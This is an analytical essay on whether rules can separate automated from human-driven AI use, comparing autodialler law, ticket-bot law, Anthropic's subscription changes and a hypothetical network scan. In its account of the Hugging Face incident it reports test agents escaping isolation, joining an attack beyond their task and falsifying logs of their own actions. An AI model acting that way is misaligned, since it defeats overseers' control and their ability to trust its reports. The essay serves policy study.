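The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires companies to get a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an automatic dialler. Congress defined such a dialler as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. This definition fit the telemarketing machines of the time, which called every number in an exchange in turn.

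By 2003 many call centres worked from lists of customers or debtors instead. Their software, called a predictive dialler, rang several people at once and estimated when a worker would be free to talk to whoever answered. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, decided that these systems were covered too, because their basic function was to dial numbers "without human intervention". Many courts then used that phrase as their test, although it does not appear in the statute's definition.

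People who received the calls did most of the enforcement. Anyone who gets an illegal call can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Recipients know that the call took place, and a few seconds of silence before a worker comes on the line suggests a predictive dialler. Once a judge lets the case proceed, their lawyers can demand the caller's records and question its engineers. A class action can seek damages for thousands of people at once. In 2014 Capital One and several debt collectors agreed to pay about $75 million to settle claims over automated calls to mobile phones.

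Companies responded by putting a person back into the process, but in a minimal role. In one widely used system, a worker called a clicker agent watched a screen and clicked to launch each call. If somebody answered, the system passed the call to a different worker, who did the talking. The clicker agents didn't choose whom to call and did little besides click.

Several courts accepted this. In *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery* (2016), a federal judge in Florida held that a debt collector's click-to-launch system was not an automatic dialler, because a person had to start each call. The appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama reached a similar result in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020), a case about a timeshare company. The judges had reason to accept the clicks as human intervention, since a person did have to act before each call and the FCC had never specified how much judgment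 that person must exercise. But the clicks did not make the calls any less disruptive for the people who received them.

The Supreme Court abandoned the test in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had received text messages warning him of logins to a Facebook account, although he had no account and had never given Facebook his number. He argued that a system that stored numbers and dialled them automatically counted as an automatic dialler. The justices unanimously rejected this, holding that the equipment must be able to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. Duguid hadn't claimed that Facebook's system could do so.

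In Facebook v. Duguid, the Supreme Court reasoned that a broader reading of the legal definition of an autodialer could cover any ordinary smartphone, since phones store numbers and can dial them automatically. Justice Sotomayor explained in a footnote that the Court would not rely on human intervention as the test because every device needs some, if only from the person who programs it. The Court declined to decide "how much automation is too much".

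The ruling removed most list-based calling from the federal definition of an automatic dialler. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022) and *Soliman v. Subway* (2024), two appeals courts held that a dialler's number generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves, not just something like the order in which the system works through a list. A company that texts its whole customer list at once therefore usually falls outside the rule on automatic diallers, even if no one clicks anything. It may still break other rules, such as those that protect people on the national Do Not Call list.

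Florida tried to fill the gap with a 2021 law that required consent for sales calls made with an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. The law led to a wave of lawsuits, and in 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and". The law now covers only systems that automate both steps, so a company that has a person click to start each call has a good argument that it doesn't apply.

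The federal ban on artificial and prerecorded voices has lasted better, because it depends on what the person who answers hears. In 2019 a jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made more than 1.8 million illegal prerecorded calls. At $500 each, the damages came to about $925 million, and an appeals court later told the trial judge to reconsider whether such a large sum was constitutional. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that voices generated by AI count as artificial. Nobody has to establish whether a person supervised the calls, only what kind of voice was speaking. (In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the statute, so a court could disagree.)

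### Ticket bots

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, became law in December 2016, after complaints that software was buying concert tickets faster than fans could. Its main provision prohibits people from getting around a security measure or other control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or keep its queue in order. That provision doesn't mention bots. People also may not sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the breach, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

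Congress avoided the telephone law's problem by making the ticketing offence depend on whether a buyer got around purchase limits or other controls, rather than on whether the buyer used software. A broker who paid fifty people to buy tickets by hand under false names might therefore break the law, while a fan whose script bought two tickets, within the limit and without getting past any control, might not.

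The Act has nevertheless produced few cases. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce it, so a fan who misses out on tickets can't sue under it. Fans also can't see why the tickets sold out, because the evidence of who bought them, and through which accounts, is on the ticket seller's computers.

The FTC announced its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the Act passed, against three New York ticket brokers and the people who ran them. It alleged that they had used automated software and hundreds of accounts in fictitious or borrowed names. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the full amount.

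No other federal case followed until 2025. In March of that year, President Trump directed the FTC by executive order to enforce the Act rigorously. In August the agency sued Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland, and three of its executives. It alleged that they had bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in 14 months for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, according to the FTC, they used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, despite a limit of six per buyer.

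That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, so most of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary fans. As with the networks of accounts that Anthropic banned for copying its models, the violation became visible only when somebody linked the accounts. Key Investment Group had sued the FTC the month before, arguing that the Act was about bots and that the company didn't use any. Whether it used bots matters much less under this law than under a rule about automated use, because the FTC's case depends on how the company got past the ticket limits.

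In September 2025 the FTC and seven states also sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits, then collected further fees when the brokers resold the tickets on its site. According to an internal review quoted in the complaint, five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events. A senior executive had written that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". Live Nation disputes the accusations. If they are true, brokers had less need for better software because the company best placed to catch them earned money by letting them continue.

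### AI subscriptions

Anthropic's dispute with the makers of outside harnesses was mostly about costs and computing capacity, not safety. In early 2026, an individual Claude subscription cost between $20 and $200 a month, with limits on use, while API customers paid for the amount of text the model read and wrote. A subscriber who ran a harness heavily could get far more use from the subscription than the same money would have bought through the API. One Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat thought a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

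On January 9, 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that outside harnesses such as OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, had stopped working with Claude subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards against programs that pass themselves off as its official client. He said that these programs caused faults Anthropic couldn't diagnose and that users then blamed Claude. The new safeguards also banned some customers by mistake. Shihipar later said Anthropic had lifted all the known bans.

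OpenCode's users adapted within days. Its makers launched a $200-a-month service of their own and worked with OpenAI so that people could use ChatGPT subscriptions in the tool. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called Anthropic's move "very customer hostile". Another developer thought the crackdown was about as gentle as one could be, because most people got an error message and kept their accounts.

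Anthropic next changed how subscribers pay to use OpenClaw, the harness that many agents on Moltbook use. From April 4, subscribers could still connect it to their Claude accounts, but they had to pay for its use separately, based on how much they used. Anthropic's email, which firloop posted in *Tell HN*, said that such tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in a post that Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes, "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30 percent on usage bought in advance, and refunds.

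As with gym memberships, subscribers who use little subsidise those who use a lot. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. In the discussion under firloop's post, one user guessed that a subscription is profitable for Anthropic if people use about 15 percent of the maximum. An agent that ran all the time would then use six to eight times as much as a typical subscriber.

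Caching is a second reason. Each request from an agent repeats most of the conversation so far, and a provider can store the part it has already processed and reuse it. Anthropic designed its own tools to allow this, but outside tools often didn't, so the same work cost the company more, according to VentureBeat (2026).

Critics on the same forum replied that Anthropic already had five-hour and weekly limits, and could lower them for everyone if they were too generous. One pointed out that Claude Code can itself run tasks on a schedule and use up a plan just as quickly, and suspected that Anthropic was really subsidising its own tools to keep people on its platform. Another suggested making heavy use count for more when it continued around the clock, which would treat people and programs alike.

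The critics were right that the rule didn't separate human-driven from automated use. A programmer who typed every request into an outside tool had to pay extra, while one who left Claude Code running overnight didn't. But the caching argument gives Anthropic a reason to treat outside tools differently, because it concerns the cost of each request, not just the number of requests.

The change was expensive for some users. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, who used OpenClaw as a personal assistant, wrote in *OpenClaw Is Dead* that running it would have cost him $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, compared with at most $200 for the subscription. He switched the assistant to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, which cut the cost about twentyfold, and kept his Claude subscription for serious coding.

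In May Anthropic announced a plan that came closer to separating human use from automated use. From June 15, "interactive" use, such as chatting or working in Claude Code at a terminal, would keep its existing limits. "Programmatic" use would draw on a separate monthly credit, charged at API prices. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* lists what counted as programmatic: the Agent SDK (Anthropic's kit for building agents), Claude Code's non-interactive mode, automated jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub, and outside apps built on the kit. The credit would be $20 on the cheapest plan and $100 or $200 on the two larger individual plans, and would expire at the end of each month.

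Under this plan, subscribers could have used OpenClaw again without paying extra until the credit ran out. Anthropic presented the credit as an addition to their subscriptions, but many developers saw it as a cut, because programmatic use had until then shared the much larger subscription limits. Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, estimated that people who used certain outside tools would get 25 times less usage. That would be right for someone who had been getting $500 worth of use from a $20 plan, but far too high for a light user.

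Even this plan sorted requests by the software that sent them. The makers of Zed, a code editor, warned that running Claude Code inside it would count towards the new credit, so someone typing every instruction there would have been treated as a programmatic user.

The change never took effect, because Anthropic paused it on June 15, the day it was due to start. Anthropic stated in its help page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that the Agent SDK, Claude Code's non-interactive mode and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. Three weeks later, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reported that Anthropic still charged the blogger extra when he signed in to an outside harness called Pi, which seems to contradict the help page. Perhaps the page covered only apps built on Anthropic's own SDK, and Pi isn't one of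 them.

OpenClaw can now make its requests by running Claude Code in non-interactive mode, according to its July documentation. On October 7 Anthropic gave the Max, Ultra and Team plans monthly API credits, which cover unattended work done with an API key. Unused credits expire each month and can't be spent in the Claude apps, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* Subscribers who sign in with their plan can still run the kit and the non-interactive mode within their usual limits.

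Anthropic's current terms concern whose software and whose account a request uses. Its legal notes for Claude Code bar outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own products or sending customers' requests through subscription accounts. Subscribers may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even if another company hosts it. The advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce the restrictions without notice.

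Anthropic can enforce this line better than most because it issues the logins and sends the bills. It doesn't have to find out whether anyone is at the keyboard. It also doesn't need to catch every violation, since a few heavy users who slip through cost it some money but probably harm nobody else, whereas a safety rule would have to be enforced much more reliably.

### What AI services lack

A rule for AI use could borrow its test from telephone or trading law, but both tests have drawbacks. Under the telephone test, one human click per action would make a session human-driven, and companies would soon hire people to click, as call centres did. The European trading test would prevent this by treating any session in which the software made a decision as automated. But it would also cover a programmer who reads and approves every change, because her agent chose what each change should be.

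The exchange's system of labels could transfer to AI more easily. None of the AI companies' rules described so far requires customers to label each request as human-driven or automated. Adding a field for this to an API would take little work, and it would let honest customers disclose which requests are automated. A provider could compare the labels with the pace of requests, as an exchange can. But it would need the customer's own records to check slower cases, such as a program that assesses loan applications at the speed of a clerk.

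CME Group can demand those records because its members agreed to a rulebook that allows it. Members also depend on access to its markets, and CME can fine them heavily for breaking a rule. None of this applies to an ordinary AI account. A provider can usually do no more than close the account, and Alibaba replaced nearly 5,000 closed accounts almost at once.

Large business customers are more like exchange members. A hospital group or an insurer signs a contract under its own name, would find it disruptive to change models, and already keeps records for its regulators. A provider could add contract terms that require the customer to label requests accurately, let the provider inspect the logs, and set a payment for each false label. The companies' security programmes already do some of this by admitting only named customers and requiring most of them to accept monitoring.

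The provider would also have to want to use those powers. It earns money from automated requests, often more than from people chatting, so it has some of the same reasons as Ticketmaster to avoid looking closely. CME Group also earns fees from automated orders, but US law requires it to police its own markets, with oversight from a federal regulator.

The public helps enforce rules on automated phone calls, and could do the same for a rule covering agents that contact people. Someone who gets an automated call or message has evidence of it, and the right to a fixed sum per violation would give them a reason to complain. Much automated use leaves the people it affects with no such evidence. A rejected job applicant gets the same email whether a manager spent ten minutes on the application or a model rejected it overnight, and finding out which happened would require the employer's records.

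## The argument for separate rules, premise by premise

The argument for separate rules on automated use rests on five claims:

1. Automation makes a model more dangerous than it is when a person decides each step.
2. A rule can define where human-driven use ends and automated use begins.
3. Somebody with the power to enforce the rule can observe which of the two is happening.
4. The rule still prevents enough harm after some people have evaded it.
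5. The cost to honest users is acceptable.

All five premises have to hold for the same rule. A perfect definition is useless if nobody can observe what it defines, and a rule that catches every offender may still be too burdensome. But the premises don't have to hold for every use of a model. They might hold for payments but not for drafting letters.

### Speed, scale and hesitation

Automation can raise the risk even when an agent is worse at the task than a person. Suppose a hacker working by hand tries five networks a day and gets into 2 percent of them, which is one break-in every ten days. An agent that tries 500 a day and gets into only 0.5 percent breaks into 2.5 networks a day, 25 times as many. Automation may also remove the chance that a person might have second thoughts.

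The best evidence on both points is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn software weaknesses into working attacks, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

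OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days examining the records. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that spread through several internal clusters over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events.

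Some agents hesitated. One paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it carried on as if it had permission. Others refused and left the board. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Although many already had the right answer, they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had found their answers.

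A person watching would have had good reason to stop this, but nobody was watching. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert on June 27, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, nine days after the attack escalated.

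The case is a poor guide to how often ordinary automated use goes wrong. OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had relaxed their safeguards to measure how well they could. It had also given them some tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. When OpenAI later tested the same tendency with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, it fell by a factor of over 100 in some cases. So the absence of a person was only one of several missing safeguards. (Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that those agents made mistakes.)

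People do serious harm too. CrowdStrike's (2026) report on the financial sector found that "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions, which Fortune (2026) explains as human attackers inside a firm's network, rose 43 percent worldwide in two years. North Korean groups, which use AI to deceive their targets, stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025. Human attackers can also be fast. CrowdStrike's (2026) threat hunting report describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, though the group may well have automated part of that. These figures show that a rule about automation would leave a large problem untouched. They don't show that human-driven use of AI is equally dangerous, because they don't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

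But a person in the loop reduces some risks much more than others. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so a reviewer there would have been a real safeguard. A thief who reviews his agent's work wants it to succeed, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did, so his review only slows it down. Automation therefore increases the risk of accidents wherever an agent can do something hard to undo, and the risk of deliberate harm mainly where volume matters, as in spam or network attacks. Neither risk rises much when a program sorts customers' emails overnight, so the claim is too broad if it covers all automated use.

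### Where to draw the line

Futures exchanges have applied a definition of automated orders for years, which is good evidence that rule-writers can produce one. The strongest evidence against this comes from the American dialler cases, where companies satisfied a test of human intervention by hiring people to click. European trading law avoids that problem, but in doing so it covers almost every trader.

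In the Hugging Face break-in, the agent that had paused read the word "GO" and reasoned that authorisation had arrived. A rule that required "approval before any consequential step" might count that message as approval, unless the rule specified that a person must give it. A statute could easily specify this, but a provider looking at the traffic would still find it hard to tell whether a person or another agent had written the message.

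A vague line between human-driven and automated use is tolerable when a rule imposes only light duties, but it is a serious defect in a ban. For example, a broad definition might count a programmer's work as automated even though she reads and approves every change her agent proposes. If the rule only requires her to label her requests, the mistake barely affects her, but if it bans automated use, she loses her tool.

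Rule-writers can also define human involvement for a single action instead of a whole session. "Did a named person see this payment and agree to it before it went out?" is a much clearer question than "Was the day's work mostly human-driven?" Like any rule that depends on human review, a rule based on the first question does not establish whether the person paid attention.

### Who can see the difference

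Hugging Face could tell that the intrusion was automated without help from the people responsible. Its log contained thousands of actions spread across many short-lived machines, and on July 16 it correctly announced that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end. But it didn't know which model the agents used or who ran them, and it wrote about an attacker and a campaign, as a victim of theft naturally would. It couldn't tell from the log alone that no person had chosen it as a target. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

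An outsider can rarely observe more than that, and a provider can often observe only a little more, because it can't see approvals in a customer's own software.

An enforcer may not need to detect automation if it can make people declare it or prove that a person was involved. CME Group does the first with order labels, and shops that use AP2 do the second with signed approvals. Both methods depend less on good detectors than on the enforcer's ability to withhold something or impose a penalty. A provider has this power over a large customer under contract but almost none over someone with a throwaway account, who is more likely to have something to hide.

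### What remains after evasion

The attacks on South Korean financial firms in September and October 2026 suggest that a determined user can get around one company's rules without much skill. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes the computer systems behind a campaign that stole data from several of the firms. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money.

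ARTEX, the open-source tool used for most of the attack, is an agent for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). It can automate finding weaknesses and planning attacks, according to Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. It ran mainly on a model from DeepSeek. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code sessions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026).

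So no single company could have stopped the campaign. If DeepSeek had checked the account holder's identity, it would probably have found the reseller. If Anthropic had banned unattended hacking, the ban would have covered only work done with its own model, and some of the Claude Code sessions ran on other companies' models. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer stopped releasing the code publicly after the attacks and that its GitHub page came down. People who had already downloaded the code presumably still have it.

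The early count of 68,000 people covered seven firms, as *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported. By October 22, regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 firms that exposed data on roughly 100,000 people, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). One attacker may not have been responsible for all of them. Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team that investigated, told Moon "All of it" when asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do.

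A review of existing controls at first seems to offer more hope. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty controls that act at "inference time", meaning while a model is answering requests. They include identity checks, rate limits, output filters and isolated workspaces for agents. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology. Ansari then rated how well each control would work against different adversaries:

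| Adversary | Controls rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| Deployer with a state's resources | 0 |

A state that runs models on its own machines can leave the controls out, so Ansari's finding that fifteen controls are ready applies only to cooperative deployers and to users of low to medium capability. The readiness ratings are judgements about products and do not come from attacking them. A second rater checked the ratings of seven controls, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

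The controls didn't stop the South Korean attacker, who looks like an easy case on this scale. The ratings are for users of a large commercial service that applies the controls. Someone with few resources can still download an open tool and buy access from a reseller, so the number of alternatives matters as much as the user's skill.

A simple formula shows how much. A rule reduces harm by the share

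s × c × (1 − d)

where s is the share of the harmful use that runs on services covered by the rule, c is the share of that use which the rule stops, and d is the share of the stopped users who do the same harm some other way. If s is 60 percent, c is 70 percent and d is 50 percent, the rule prevents 21 percent of the harm. If d rises to 90 percent, it prevents about 4 percent, although the provider's detectors are just as good as before and honest users pay just as much. OpenAI expects many models outside the company, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own soon. If that happens, d will rise for any rule that only the leading companies apply.

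Preventing 21 percent of a serious harm may still be worthwhile. The claim is much stronger for accidents. Companies don't switch to less careful providers to let their agents misbehave, so d is close to zero, and they have good reason to apply the controls themselves. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it doesn't depend on catching anyone who was trying to hide.

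### What honest users give up

When few accounts break a rule, most of the accounts a detector flags belong to honest people. A less obvious harm is to people who need automated use to defend themselves. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its log. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

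Hugging Face described this as an asymmetry, since no usage policy had restrained the attacker's agents. Willison thinks the incident makes the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. The safeguards reacted to the content of the requests, not to automation, so the case isn't direct evidence of the harm a rule on automated use would do. But the analysis was automated for speed, and a ban on unattended security work would have stopped it too.

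Exceptions for verified defenders would reduce this problem if they were in place before an emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest security tier within two days, but the intrusion at Hugging Face spread over a weekend. Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A two-person software project probably can't follow that advice, though a large company can fairly easily.

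Privacy is harder to protect with exceptions, because a provider has to monitor everyone to find the few who break the rule. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether privacy laws allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need. The more carefully people evade a rule, the more detail the provider needs. Avis cites a researcher's worry, reported in Scientific American, that companies can't catch the cleverer attempts to copy their models without violating everyone's privacy. Making a rule harder to evade will therefore often mean less privacy for honest users.

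Wrongly flagging a customer is easiest to accept when the customer only has to slow down or add a label, and hardest when the provider closes the account.

### Five rules for an unattended network scan

Suppose a hospital group hires a testing firm to scan its computers for weaknesses. The firm starts an agent on Friday evening, the agent scans 4,000 computers over the weekend, and an employee reads the findings on Monday. The same weekend, a criminal uses the same kind of agent to scan 4,000 computers without their owners' permission. Both scans are automated, and they differ in whether the owners gave permission, which can't be determined from a request to the model.

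A provider or regulator could choose among at least five rules:

| Rule | What the enforcer must observe | Who can cheat | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated scanning | Whether a person decides each step | Anyone who hires people to click, or uses a model outside the ban | Testing firms and their clients |
| Presumption of automation unless a person is shown | Proof that a person is deciding | Anyone who can supply a person to pass the check | People working by hand who struggle to prove it |
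| Limits on actions and volume, whoever acts | How many computers the account scans, and what it does to them | Anyone with many accounts or several providers | Owners of large networks |
| Verified access | The customer's identity and the owner's permission | People with borrowed, stolen or forged credentials | Applicants, especially small ones, and the provider's reviewers |
| Human-review records open to audit | Who reviewed which action, and when | The deployer, a careless reviewer or the agent | The deployer, its clients and the auditors |

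A ban would mainly burden the hospitals. If an employee of the testing firm had to approve the scan of each computer, and each approval took 30 seconds, the approvals would take about 33 hours. The firm would charge for those hours, and the hospitals would probably order fewer scans. The provider could catch a criminal who scanned thousands of computers in an hour, but it would have much more trouble catching one who worked slowly. The ban wouldn't affect a criminal who ran an open model.

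A presumption of automation spares the provider from having to detect it. The testing firm's scan really is automated, so the firm has nothing to prove and follows the rules for automated scans. The presumption suits an API, where software sends every request anyway. It suits a chat app less well, because a student who types each command herself would have to keep showing that she was there. If an automated scan only has to leave a log, few people will bother to dispute the label. But if the provider refuses automated scans altogether, the presumption becomes a ban, and everyone has a reason to pay somebody to pass the check.

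**Limits on volume and actions** apply no matter who is deciding. A provider might let any account scan 100 computers a day and forbid it to break into any of them. It could count the targets in the model's tool calls, though a dishonest customer's harness might disguise some of them. Ansari judges that rate limits work against users with few resources and are one of only three controls that remain even partly effective against a state-level deployer. But the hospitals would need 40 days for a scan that should take a weekend. A criminal with 40 accounts could finish the same scan in a day unless the provider noticed that the accounts were linked.

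**Verified access** could let the testing firm go beyond the limit. Besides checking the firm's identity, the provider would want the hospitals' written consent and a list of the network addresses that the agent may scan, because a genuine tester can scan a network without permission and, as banks have found, criminals can borrow or forge identities. The provider could then confirm the consent with the hospitals and block tool calls aimed at other addresses. The agent could run unattended all weekend. Someone who stole the firm's key could still scan the hospitals but not a bank. The provider would have to keep a file of customers' documents, and the paperwork and waiting may make a volunteer who tests software for free give up.

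**Review records** matter after the agent has found a weakness, when someone has to decide whether to test it by breaking in. The testing firm would record who made that decision, when, and what information they had, and an auditor could compare a sample of the records with the agent's actions. This does nothing to stop criminals, who won't keep records or be audited. It can make an honest firm more careful, and it gives investigators evidence after an accident.

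The records would need protection from the agent as well as from the firm. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, agents had falsified the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this, but couldn't rule out having missed subtler cases. The firm should therefore keep its log where the agent can't change it. A provider can also sign the model's tool calls, as Anthropic and Google already do. Ansari considers this the most robust of the twenty controls. A signature would help an auditor establish what the model had asked to do, but not whether a person had read the request. Criminals might steal the log because it would list the hospitals' unrepaired weaknesses, so each extra copy for an auditor adds some risk.

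For scanning, the best approach would probably be to set a low limit for everyone, allow a higher one for verified customers with the owner's consent, and require those customers to keep review records for any attempt to break in. The provider wouldn't have to work out whether a person was at the keyboard.

A criminal who uses an open tool with a model outside these rules would escape them, and the hospitals would have to rely on their own defences. In South Korea, several of the breaches came through supporting systems that employees or loan brokers used, not through the core banking systems. Meyers blamed "no security and poor hygiene" in the systems the attacker got into. An unattended agent can do the tedious work of checking thousands of such neglected systems over a weekend. A ban on automated scanning would make that work more expensive for the hospitals, while the criminal carried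 on.
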